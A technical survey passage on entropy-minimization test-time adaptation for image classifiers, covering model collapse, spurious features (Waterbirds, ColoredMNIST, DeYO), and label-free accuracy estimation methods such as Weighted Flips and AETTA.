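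Resets limit how long errors can accumulate, but they don't guarantee that adaptation helps between them. On the hard runs, a Swin transformer was 8.0% accurate with resets and 9.3% accurate without any adaptation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after every reset and that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. It also reports long-run decline on artistic renditions and other style changes, so the problem is not limited to synthetic corruptions.

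Nor is the decline universal. According to *The Entropy Enigma*, Tent's accuracy did not degrade on CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images.

### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

The clustering account also suggests a way to estimate a model's accuracy without labels. Before adaptation, datasets on which the model is more accurate tend to have better clustered embeddings. Entropy minimization should have less to rearrange in such a dataset, so fewer predictions should change. Press and colleagues turned this into a method called Weighted Flips:

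1. Record the unadapted model's predictions and confidence on 1,000 images.
2. Adapt the model with RDumb for 1,000 steps, just before the first reset.
3. Find the images whose predicted class has changed, and add up their initial confidence percentiles (as fractions from 0 to 1). A change in a confident prediction therefore counts for more.
4. Convert the total $x$ into an accuracy estimate in percent.

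For the last step they fitted a curve to labeled images, using clean ImageNet and the corruptions that ImageNet-C reserves for tuning:

$$f(x) = 0.00036x^2 - 0.32x + 75.66$$

If 200 predictions change and their average percentile is 0.5, their percentiles add up to 100 and the model's estimated accuracy before adaptation is 47%. A large number of changes suggests that the model started with many errors, but we can't tell from that number whether adaptation corrected them.

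Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points. The table compares this average error with those of two other methods. One uses the model's average confidence as the accuracy estimate. The other, COT, measures how far the model's outputs on the new data are from its outputs on source-like data.

| Dataset | Average confidence | COT | Weighted Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
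| ImageNet-C | 10.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 23.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 34.6 | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| Deliberately obfuscated images | 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Cartoons and drawings | 15.7 | 1.6 | 13.3 |
| NINCO (classes not in ImageNet) | 50.3 | 20.3 | 18.1 |
| ImageNet-A (chosen for difficulty) | 45.1 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
| All 23 datasets | 26.0 | 8.2 | 5.8 |

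On the obfuscated images, an error of 99.9 points means that the model was almost completely confident and almost always wrong. Weighted Flips still came within five points because many of those confident predictions changed during adaptation.

The weighting contributes little, since counting the changed predictions without weighting them gave an average error of 6.3 points with the same type of curve. Press and colleagues also found that stopping after 500 steps lowered the average error on ten of the datasets from 4.1 to 3.0 points, so their main results do not depend on an especially favorable stopping point. But COT was more accurate than Weighted Flips on all four collections of noisy and otherwise corrupted images, and much more accurate on cartoons and drawings.

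It also did badly on CIFAR-10, where the average error was 16.6 points even with a newly fitted curve. Only zero to five predictions changed per corrupted dataset, which left almost nothing to measure. Tent's entropy step usually improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by about three points, which would require at least 30 changes in 1,000 predictions. The adaptation here may therefore have been too weak to test the method fairly.

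The failures on NINCO and ImageNet-A are more serious. No prediction can be correct on NINCO, because its classes are not among the model's options, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Yet Weighted Flips estimated accuracies of roughly 20%. On the fitted curve, that corresponds to a total of about 240 out of a possible 500, so about half of the predictions, weighted by confidence, stayed the same during adaptation although nearly all were wrong. Counting changes cannot distinguish a prediction that stays the same because it is correct from one that stays the same because the image is firmly in the wrong cluster.

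## Does entropy minimization remove spurious features or reinforce them?

An image can be firmly in the wrong cluster because the model relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the source data but not in the target. Suppose most waterbirds in a training set appear in front of water. The model may confidently classify a landbird beside a lake as a waterbird, and minimizing entropy could make it even more confident. Yet *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, by Chen and colleagues, proves that entropy minimization can make a model stop using such a feature. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports experiments in which adaptation made models do worse on the images where the feature is misleading.

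### A model with one signal and one spurious feature

Chen and colleagues split each input into a signal $x_1$, which determines the label in the target, and a spurious part $x_2$. In the target, $x_2$ is Gaussian with mean zero and independent of both the label and the signal. A linear model predicts the class from the sign of a score, $w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$, so any weight on $x_2$ only adds noise.

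In place of entropy, they minimize

$$L(w) = \mathbb E\big[e^{-|w\cdot x|}\big]$$

Like entropy, the loss $L$ falls almost exponentially as the score moves away from zero, but its gradient is largest at the boundary, where the gradient of entropy is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent on $L$ takes the same steps as training with an exponential loss on hard pseudo-labels that are updated after every step. In their experiment with two classes of colored digits, minimizing $L$ had the same effect as minimizing true entropy.

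After each gradient step, they rescale the weight vector to length 1. The model then can't lower the loss by scaling up all its weights and has to change their relative sizes. The theorem has three conditions:

- The signal forms clusters that each have a single peak and gradual sides (log-concave and smooth densities), and some classifier that uses only the signal has a low loss. This means the clusters lie well away from that classifier's boundary.
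- The starting classifier also has a low loss on the target.
- The starting classifier makes limited use of the spurious feature. The signal weights have length at least 1/2, and the variance of $w_2\cdot x_2$ is below a small constant. Chen and colleagues give 0.03 as a workable value, so the spurious part may change the score by a standard deviation of at most 0.17.

With small enough steps, the length of $w_2$ then falls below any chosen $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of unlabeled inputs needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the remaining spurious weight takes a fixed number of extra steps but 16 times as much data.

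Chen and colleagues describe the second condition as decent accuracy, but $L$ contains no labels. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves $L$ unchanged, so the theorem also covers a classifier that is nearly always wrong. Such a classifier would lose its spurious weight but stay wrong. For a one-dimensional signal with two Gaussian classes, Chen and colleagues also prove that descent reaches the best possible classifier, but this stronger result requires a low initial error on the target.

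### Why the spurious weight shrinks

$L$ doesn't directly penalize the use of $x_2$, but the weight on $x_2$ can still fall. Suppose the signal contributes $\mu = 3$ to the score, and the spurious part adds or subtracts 1 equally often. The loss is then $e^{-4}=0.018$ in one case and $e^{-2}=0.135$ in the other, an average of 0.077. Without the spurious part, it would be $e^{-3}=0.050$. Because the loss curve is convex on each side of zero, a misleading color raises the loss more than a helpful one lowers it, so descent reduces the spurious weight.

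The opposite happens if $\mu$ is 0. Adding or subtracting 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, so descent increases the spurious weight. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, descent switches from increasing the weight to shrinking it at a signal score of about 1.3. Whether the weight shrinks overall depends on how many inputs lie on each side of this point and how much each one affects the weight. The theorem's conditions ensure that the inputs with strong signals have the larger total effect, so the weight shrinks.

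The requirement is somewhat stricter for true entropy. With $L$, the turning point approaches zero as the spurious contribution shrinks, so even fairly weak signals help remove what remains. With entropy, the turning point stays near a logit of 1.54, because entropy is concave until its gradient peaks there. Inputs with weaker signals increase the spurious weight, however small it already is.

### Two ways for it to grow

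Chen and colleagues give two examples where the spurious weight grows. In one, the model starts with no weight on the signal $x_1$, so its score is pure noise. If the spurious feature $x_2$ has variance 1, raising its weight from 1 to 2 lowers the average loss from 0.52 to 0.34, although the model is still right only half the time. The signal weight stays at zero because $x_1$ is independent of the score, so the gradient contributions from positive and negative predictions cancel exactly.

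In the other example, the model is already accurate. Suppose 99% of the inputs have signal scores of 10 or −10, all on the correct side, and the other 1% have a signal score of 0. If the spurious part has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model is right 99.5% of the time and its average loss is 0.007. But the confident inputs contribute almost no gradient. By direct calculation, the 1% push the spurious weight up about 180 times as hard as the other 99% push it down.

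If the large group had signal scores of 3 and −3 instead, its push would be about six times as strong as the small group's, and the spurious weight would shrink. The model would be just as accurate but less confident. The theorem requires clusters to have gradual sides, which rules out the case where the spurious weight grows.

### Colored digits and blond hair

To test the theory on neural networks, Chen and colleagues colored the MNIST digits with a mix of two colors. In the ten-class version, each source image had a 0.95 probability of getting a mix from a range reserved for its digit, and otherwise got a random mix. The two-class version, which separates digits 0–4 from 5–9, had a weaker correlation between color and class. In the target data for both versions, color was independent of class.

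They also trained a network to predict gender from celebrity photographs in the CelebA collection. The source contained only blond men and non-blond women, while the 57,000 unlabeled target photographs kept the collection's natural mix. The table gives percent accuracy on the target.

| Data | Source model | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes | 94 | 96 |
| Digits, ten classes, color probability 0.95 | 82 | 91 |
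| Digits, ten classes, color probability 0.97 | 72 | 67 |
| CelebA | 81 | 88 |

Raising the color probability from 0.95 to 0.97 turned a gain of nine points into a loss of five. This is good evidence that the initial reliance on the spurious feature matters, although it is a single comparison and the two models had different numbers of adaptation epochs (300 and 50). The model that got worse was 98% accurate on source data, so testing it there would not have revealed the problem.

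To see how individual predictions changed on the two-class digits, they also recolored each test digit 1,000 times and compared the logits before and after adaptation. If the theory is right, the average logit over all colors should keep its sign and grow in magnitude, while the spread between colors should shrink. This held for 9,251 of the 10,000 digits, but the predicted class of most of those never changed. The more useful figure is for the 349 digits that adaptation corrected, where it held for 271, or 78%. It also held for 45 of the 86 digits that became wrong. This can happen when the model would misclassify a digit by its shape but gets it right because of its color, so the prediction becomes wrong once color matters less.

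The CelebA result is further from the theorem. Training kept the loss on labeled source photographs, so this was not test-time adaptation. But relying on hair color lowers that loss, so the improvement probably came from the entropy term. The corrected predictions were mostly for blond women, men who were not blond, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles. The target set was also not built to make hair color independent of gender. If blond hair is more common among the women in the collection, as one would expect, the correlation in the target was the reverse of the one in the source.

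### Confidence that comes from the background

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* explains how adapting on a confident prediction can make a model worse. It distinguishes features that correlate with the label in both training and test data, such as a bird's shape, from features that do so only in training, such as the background. Entropy depends only on their combined effect on the score, so you can't tell from entropy which kind produced the confidence.

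Suppose a linear model gives shape and background equal weight. One photograph has a shape value of 0.9 and a background value of 0.1, and another has the reverse. The model gives both the same score, so its predictions have the same entropy, but an entropy-minimizing update has a different effect for each. Suppose the difference between the classes' average features is 0.4 for shape and −0.4 for background. The dot product of this difference with the photograph's features is 0.32 for the first photograph and −0.32 for the second, so only the update on the second lowers the difference between the classes' average logits.

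This example depends on the background correlation being reversed in the target. If background were independent of the class, its difference would be 0 and the second photograph's dot product would be 0.04, which is not harmful by this definition. But the update would still add nine times as much to the background weight as to the shape weight. This would spread out the scores within each class without bringing the class averages closer, so the harm would fall on birds with misleading backgrounds.

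The Waterbirds dataset tests this second case. Its images place cut-out birds on separate backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while in the test set bird and background are uncorrelated. Researchers report accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background, because a model that relies on the background does badly on the two that are rare in training.

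In the combination with the lowest accuracy, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy, where the model was most confident, was the least accurate. A technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction showed that the model relied mostly on the bird when it was confident and right, and relatively more on the background when it was confident and wrong. Selecting low-entropy images, as EATA does, would therefore favor some of the images the model is most likely to misclassify.

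### Shuffling the image

To find predictions that depend on shape, the same paper introduces a method called DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object". It cuts an image $x$ into a 4×4 grid and shuffles the patches to get $x'$. Shuffling destroys the object's shape but leaves colors and textures mostly intact. DeYO then measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class $\hat y$ falls:

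$$\text{PLPD}(x, x') = p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x')$$

PLPD stands for "pseudo-label probability difference". If the probability of "waterbird" drops from 0.95 to 0.35, the difference is 0.60, and the prediction evidently depended on shape. If it drops only to 0.90, the model may have been recognizing water.

DeYO updates the model only on images whose entropy is below one threshold and whose difference is above another (0.5 for the datasets with spurious correlations). It also gives more weight to images with lower entropy and larger differences. The other main test used a different version of ColoredMNIST, with two classes and two colors. Color matches the class for 80% of training images but only 10% of test images, so the correlation is reversed. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "worst" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and color or background. SAR skips images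 with uncertain predictions and looks for weights that keep entropy low even when they change slightly.

| Method | ColoredMNIST average | ColoredMNIST worst | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.4 | 20.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| Tent | 57.1 | 9.8 | 83.0 | 54.1 |
| EATA | 60.8 | 18.0 | 82.4 | 52.4 |
| SAR | 58.4 | 12.4 | 82.6 | 53.4 |
| DeYO | 78.2 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 73.9 |

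On Waterbirds, Tent barely changed average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points. Some of that drop may come from updating the normalization statistics, since the comparison doesn't test that step alone. DeYO, by contrast, raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on Waterbirds and 47 points on ColoredMNIST. This is strong evidence that the choice of images used for adaptation can determine whether it reinforces a spurious feature.

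The shape test is also informative on ordinary corruptions, though less decisive. Under severe Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, confident predictions that depended on shape were right 49% of the time, compared with 34% for other confident predictions. But selection accounts for only a small part of DeYO's improvement on corrupted images. On the 15 corruptions at level 5, Tent's accuracy was 43.1%. It rose to 44.7% with only the two selection rules, 47.1% with only the weights, and 48.6% with the full method.

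### Why the results differ

The two papers used data that differ in several ways. The table's results after adaptation come from entropy minimization on Chen and colleagues' colored digits and from Tent on the other two datasets.

| Data | Link to class in the target | Distribution of the feature | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class digits, probability 0.95 | none | evenly spread | 82 → 91 |
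| Ten-class digits, probability 0.97 | none | evenly spread | 72 → 67 |
| Waterbirds | none | land or water | 83.2 → 83.0 |
| ColoredMNIST | reversed | two colors | 63.4 → 57.1 |

Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes only that the spurious feature is independent of the label in the target, although *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* describes their setting as one in which the feature does not exist there. The spurious feature is also independent of the label in the Waterbirds test set, so breaking the correlation is not enough to make entropy minimization safe.

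An invented example separates the possible causes. Each digit has a shape value and a color value, both either 1 or −1, and its class is its shape value. The score is the sum of the two values, each multiplied by its own weight. The table shows one descent step of size 1 on $L$, without rescaling.

| Starting weights (shape, color) | Color matches class | Starting accuracy | Weights after one step |
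|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 50% | 100% | 2.21, 0.84 |
| 1, 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.84, 2.21 |
| 2, 1 | 10% | 100% | 2.34, 0.67 |
| 1, 2 | 10% | 10% | 0.67, 2.34 |

When color is independent of the class, splitting the unlabeled digits by color gives clusters just as clean as splitting them by shape, so minimizing entropy strengthens whichever feature the model already relies on more. Reversing the correlation between color and class makes the weights change faster in either case but doesn't change which feature is strengthened.

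If the model starts with more weight on shape than on color, the change in weights can correct mistakes. Suppose a blurred digit has a shape value of only 0.4 and a misleading color. With starting weights of 2 for shape and 1 for color, its score is −0.20, so the model misclassifies it. After the step in the first row, the score is 0.04 and the prediction is correct.

Suppose that color is a Gaussian variable with variance 1 instead of having two values. Many digits then have a nearly neutral color, and a model that relies on color is uncertain about them. Starting from a shape weight of 1 and a color weight of 2, one step gives about 1.06 and 2.09. Both weights grow, but shape grows faster in proportion, and with rescaling it eventually outweighs color. With two distinct colors, the same starting weights shifted toward color.

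Whether the inputs also cluster by the spurious feature can therefore decide the outcome. Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes a Gaussian feature, and their target digits had colors that were evenly spread or concentrated around a neutral mix. Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST both have two distinct groups. This fits the results well, but the loss of accuracy at a color probability of 0.97 shows that a feature without distinct groups can also do harm if the model relies on it enough. (Under squared loss, where descent is power iteration, the amount by which each feature varies decides the outcome instead.)

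No experiment in either paper changed the clustering while keeping everything else the same. The procedures also differed. Chen and colleagues adapted a small network over up to 300 passes through the target data, whereas the Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST experiments changed only the normalization parameters in a single pass. Experiments have directly tested only one of these causes, the model's initial reliance on the spurious feature.

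### A better average with a worse worst group

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*. On ColoredMNIST, Tent lowered average accuracy from 63.5% to 56.5% and worst-group accuracy from 20.1% to 9.0%, close to the earlier results. On Waterbirds, it raised average accuracy from 81.8% to 83.6% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 55.0%, so the average alone would have made adaptation look successful.

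On ColoredMNIST, predictions were correct for about 68% of the images EATA chose for updates and 77% of those DeYO chose. This nine-point difference seems too small to explain why DeYO's worst-group accuracy ended up 48 points higher. Which mistakes a method includes may matter more than how many, because mistakes that all depend on color push the shared weights in the same direction, while unrelated mistakes partly cancel out.

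Nguyen and colleagues' method adds a second test, which slightly changes an image's style, such as its contrast, inside the network. A prediction that holds under this change but not under the shuffling is probably correct, and the opposite pattern suggests a mistake. Under one type of noise on ImageNet-C, 71% of the predictions in the first group were right and 82% of those in the second were wrong. The method minimizes entropy on the first group and maximizes it on the second. In the paper's experiments, its worst-group accuracy was 68.8% on ColoredMNIST and 72.5% on Waterbirds, slightly above DeYO's.

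Testing for shape helps only if shape is the reliable feature. On Office-Home, where a model trained on one style of image (such as clip art) has to classify objects in other styles, Tent raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.1%, while DeYO left it unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that recognizing some of these images depends on texture or fine detail. DeYO users therefore need to know something about which features to trust, and they cannot learn this from the unlabeled data alone.

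Even with the shape test, runs that reach similarly low entropy can differ widely in accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* ran DeYO five times on images with severe zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate. Zoom blur involves no deliberate spurious correlation, so the experiment doesn't show that the less accurate runs relied on one.

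*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account for medical images. It finds that entropy minimization tightens existing clusters, including incorrect ones, until the model predicts a single class. Its remedy is to give each predicted class equal influence on the loss. This helps when a model predicts some classes too often, but it would not stop a model from relying on a spurious feature that divides the inputs evenly. In the two-color example, a model that relies entirely on color predicts each class half the time.

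### Using the feature instead of removing it

A feature that is misleading at first can become useful. In the invented example with starting weights of 2 and 1 and reversed colors, the color weight falls past zero to about −1.1, so the model now treats color as evidence for the other class. Shape had the larger weight at the start, so the model's early predictions were accurate enough for it to learn the new meaning of color.

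*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) does this deliberately. It trains a separate predictor on the features whose link to the label changes between datasets, using pseudo-labels from the target. Some of those pseudo-labels are wrong, so it corrects the resulting probabilities. If the pseudo-labels are right with probability $h_0$ for one class and $h_1$ for the other, and the predictor gives the second class a probability $s$, the corrected probability is

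$$\frac{s + h_0 - 1}{h_0 + h_1 - 1}$$

For example, if the pseudo-labels are right 80% of the time for both classes, the formula changes a predicted probability of 0.74 to 0.90. The formula is exact only if, within each class, pseudo-label errors are unrelated to the features that the new predictor uses. If the initial model relies on color, its errors are correlated with color. The correction then treats these systematic errors as random noise and makes the new predictor more confident in them.

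## When does lower entropy stop meaning higher accuracy?

A model is usually more accurate on images for which its predictions have low entropy. But when two versions of a model are compared, the one with lower average entropy may or may not be more accurate. Entropy minimization relies on the lower-entropy version being more accurate, and evidence about individual images can't establish that.

In the following invented example, a model classifies 100 images before and after adaptation.

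| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 60 at 0.2 nats, 90% right | 90 at 0.1 nats, 70% right |
| Uncertain predictions | 40 at 0.6 nats, 50% right | 10 at 0.6 nats, 40% right |
| Average entropy | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 67% |

Confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones both before and after entropy minimization. But average entropy more than halves while accuracy drops by seven points, because confident predictions become less likely to be right.

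*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun et al., 2023) reports a similar result on ImageNet-C. Tent and ETA had almost the same average error across the models tested, 56.58% and 56.56%. But the models' average confidence differed from their accuracy by 12.7 percentage points after Tent and 34.4 after ETA. Because both methods raise confidence, these gaps almost certainly reflect overconfidence, which means ETA made the models much more confident than Tent did, with almost no gain in accuracy.

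They also compared ways to choose among several Tent runs without target labels. The table shows how many percentage points the run chosen by an entropy-based criterion fell short of the best available run. In Camelyon17, the model has to classify tissue images from different hospitals as tumor or non-tumor.

| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
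| Network architecture | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Adaptation steps | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 33.1 |
| Learning rate | 8.9 | 20.5 | 10.2 | 48.4 |
| Batch size | 3.3 | 42.3 | 35.9 | 46.7 |

Entropy worked well for choosing an architecture but very poorly for choosing a learning rate or batch size. On Camelyon17, the run chosen by entropy from those with different learning rates was at most 51.6% accurate, about as good as guessing between two classes. This is probably because some settings made the model collapse, and a collapsed model has very low entropy.

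### Similar entropy, different accuracy

Collapse is an extreme case, but even runs that all improve the model can end with similar entropy and very different accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* reports five DeYO runs on severe zoom blur that adapted to one image at a time and differed only in the random seed. One run ended with an entropy of 0.247 and was 45.1% accurate, while another ended with a slightly lower entropy, 0.241, but was only 34.6% accurate.

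The paper calls this underspecification, meaning that the loss does not determine which of several quite different models the procedure produces. Each run moved the normalization parameters about 0.92 from their starting values, and two runs ended about 0.51 apart on average, so their directions of movement differed by only about 32 degrees. The runs shared much of their movement, but the remaining differences were enough to change accuracy by as much as 12 points.

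All five runs were probably more accurate than the unadapted model, since their mean and spread match the paper's results for a vision transformer that was 27.1% accurate before adaptation. Zoom blur was an unusual case. On the other 14 corruptions, the standard deviation of DeYO's accuracy was at most 1.7 points, and on 11 of them it was at most 0.3. Tent was 49.1% accurate on zoom blur, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The experiment is good evidence that entropy can fail to identify the better model, but it doesn't show that most adaptation is this unpredictable.

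Averaging the predictions of several separately adapted copies gave 47.2%, more than the best of the five single runs. A user can do this without knowing which copy is best.

### Seventy-five conditions

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) adapted one network separately to each of the 75 conditions in CIFAR-10-C, which cover 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Each condition had 10,000 images, and they restored the network's original weights before each one. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

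| Severity | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent | Points gained from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 1.9 |

Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, 12.2 of which came from new normalization statistics. It helped most with noise (28 points) and least with weather effects (5 points). In the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, the new statistics raised accuracy from 27.1% to 63.7%, and the entropy step then raised it to 67.0%.

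Tent reduced accuracy in six of the 75 conditions: brightness at the three mildest levels, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at the mildest level. The unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate on these images. The losses were small. At the mildest brightness level, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.14 points, and new statistics alone lowered it by 0.79, so most of this loss did not come from minimizing entropy.

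These results contradict a simple rule that adaptation helps under mild shifts and fails under severe ones. At severity 5, the new statistics had already raised average accuracy to about 80%, so the entropy step started from mostly correct predictions. Severe corruption may be much more dangerous for a network if new statistics cannot restore its accuracy first.

Guha Majumdar and Saha's own version of EATA had almost no effect. Its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by an average of 0.09 points. They attribute this to EATA's filtering of unreliable images, but its filter for redundant images is a more likely cause. This filter skips an image if its predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 to a running average of earlier predictions. If that average gives ten classes equal probability, every possible prediction has a similarity of at least 0.32, so the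 filter skips every image. The result is therefore better evidence about this threshold than about EATA in general.

The study also used only one network. It recorded accuracy but not the entropy of individual predictions, so it cannot show whether entropy fell in the six harmed conditions. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran a stream of 256 batches without resets and found no collapse, but this stream was far shorter than the streams of millions of images on which Tent eventually failed.

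### How a severe shift leads to collapse

Suppose heavy fog makes 100 photographs of cats look much alike to a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. The network labels 60 of them "dog" with probability 0.82 and the other 40 "cat" with probability 0.60. The entropy gradient has a magnitude of 0.224 for each "dog" prediction and 0.097 for each "cat" prediction. If all the photographs respond equally to an update, the total push is 13.4 toward "dog" and 3.9 toward "cat". As updates continue, the 40 correct predictions also become "dog" and then add to the push in that direction.

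If the 60 confident predictions had been "cat" and the 40 uncertain ones "dog", the same update would have corrected 40 mistakes. In both cases, the confident majority of a cluster determines the direction of the update. Under a severe shift, several clusters may start on the same wrong side of a boundary. Their gradients then add up, and the shared parameters make that class more probable for images of every kind.

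In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) found that when Tent adapted a network to a sequence of CIFAR-100-C corruptions, accuracy fell while confidence rose and the predictions concentrated on a few classes. EATA did even worse in the same test. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 76.6 percentage points, so its confidence averaged at least 76.6% and its accuracy was at most 23.4%.

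Collapse can happen especially quickly when a model adapts to one image at a time. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) adapted a network with group normalization to CIFAR-10 images with severe Gaussian noise, and it soon predicted the same class for every image. They attribute this to a few early images with very high loss. The timing of the collapse is consistent with that explanation, but they also used Tent's standard settings, which Wang and colleagues had chosen for batches of images. With one image per update, the model takes many more steps over the same data, which could itself cause a collapse.

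*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* provides the most detailed recent measurements. The table shows percent accuracy for a ResNet-50 with group normalization on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The mix of classes changed over the stream, with some classes much more common than others at any given time.

| Corruption | Unadapted | Tent | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 17.9 | 1.7 | 40.3 |
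| Fog | 33.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Snow | 40.4 | 8.9 | 53.2 |
| Frost | 47.4 | 13.7 | 51.8 |
| Contrast | 36.3 | 48.4 | 52.9 |
| Pixelation | 28.4 | 54.9 | 59.5 |
| All 15 corruptions | 30.6 | 21.2 | 41.7 |

Tent lowered accuracy on 10 of the 15 corruptions. The model uses group normalization, which does not recompute statistics from the batch, so the entropy updates alone caused these drops. Selecting images with DeYO prevented most of the drops, but not the one on fog.

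Besides severity, unequal class sizes can lead to collapse, even when every prediction is correct. Initial accuracy doesn't explain the differences. The model started at 47.4% on frost and did much worse after adaptation, but it started at only 28.4% on pixelated images and almost doubled its accuracy. How the mistakes are distributed among classes may matter as much as how many there are, but these figures can't separate the two effects.

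### The type of shift and the starting model

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared ten adaptation methods in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*. The benefit varied greatly with the quality and other properties of the pretrained model. No method could handle all the common types of shift, even when tuned with information that a real user would not have. They also found settings extremely hard to choose, because each update affects how the model handles later batches.

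Most evidence in favor of entropy minimization concerns covariate shift, such as image corruptions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also surveys only covariate shift, but distinguishes it from three other types. Label shift changes how common each class is, as when a medical model moves to a region where the disease is more frequent. Conditional shift changes what the members of a class look like. In the survey's example, "car" mostly means sedans in training and trucks in use. Concept shift changes the correct label for the same input. Road features that indicate "safe" on a dry day may indicate "unsafe" on a wet one.

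Under pure concept shift, the inputs have the same distribution as before, so the model's predictions and their entropy do not change, but accuracy can still fall to any level. No quantity computed from unlabeled inputs, including entropy, can reveal the drop.

Entropy minimization can also fail to help under covariate shift. Kim and colleagues report that Tent and two similar methods either did not improve accuracy or reduced it on satellite images from later years than the training data.

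### Estimating accuracy from dropout

One existing rule uses entropy itself as a warning sign and restores the original weights when a moving average of the entropy falls below a fixed threshold. Lee and colleagues tested this rule alongside AETTA, their method for estimating accuracy without target labels or source data.

AETTA uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. For each image, it compares the network's normal prediction with ten predictions made under dropout and records how often they disagree. The idea builds on earlier work with separately trained networks. Suppose a fraction $q_k$ of many such networks assign an image to class $k$. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree with probability

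$$1-\sum_k q_k^2$$

Suppose several networks vote on an input, and a share $q_k$ of them choose class $k$. If the votes are calibrated, meaning that class $k$ is correct with probability $q_k$, a randomly chosen network is wrong as often as two networks drawn independently at random disagree. For votes of 80% and 20%, both probabilities are 32%. AETTA uses the disagreement between dropout copies of a network to estimate its error, on the assumption that the copies behave like independently trained networks.

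Collapse breaks the calibration assumption. If every copy predicts "dog" for every image, they never disagree, although most predictions are wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the disagreement by a correction:

$$\text{estimated error} = \left(\frac{H_{\text{avg}}}{H_{\max}}\right)^{-3}\times\text{disagreement}$$

Here $H_{\text{avg}}$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and $H_{\max}$ is its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes. If predictions concentrate on so few classes that $H_{\text{avg}}$ is half its maximum, the correction multiplies the disagreement by eight, so a disagreement of 10% gives an estimated error of 80%.

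This correction has three weaknesses that follow from the formula. If the copies never disagree, the estimate is zero regardless of the correction. If a batch consists mostly of dogs, a correct model looks as if it has collapsed. A batch of 64 images cannot cover 1,000 classes, so even 64 fully confident and correct predictions, each for a different class, would give a correction of 4.6.

Lee and colleagues tested AETTA with a ResNet-18 and six adaptation methods on three corruption benchmarks, with the corruptions applied separately and in sequence. AETTA's average error was between 5.1 and 9.6 points, while using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 6.4 to 40.7 points. Part of AETTA's error is unavoidable because each estimate covers only 64 images. If a model is right half the time, its accuracy on a batch that size varies by about five points by chance. AETTA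 did worst when EATA was adapting to separate CIFAR-100-C corruptions, with an error of 20.2 points compared with 8.2 for a competing method.

They then used the estimates to decide when to restore the original weights, which they did if estimated accuracy declined over ten batches or dropped below a threshold such as 20%. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with never resetting. SAR, CoTTA, RoTTA and SoTTA are methods designed to be more stable than Tent.

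| Reset rule | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | RoTTA | SoTTA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy below a threshold | 24.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| AETTA's estimate | 36.8 | 48.6 | −5.7 | 1.6 | −6.0 | −5.0 | 11.7 |
| At every change of corruption | 38.9 | 22.2 | −3.3 | 1.5 | −7.6 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| After every batch | 33.6 | 51.3 | −7.0 | 1.7 | −22.6 | −26.4 | 5.1 |

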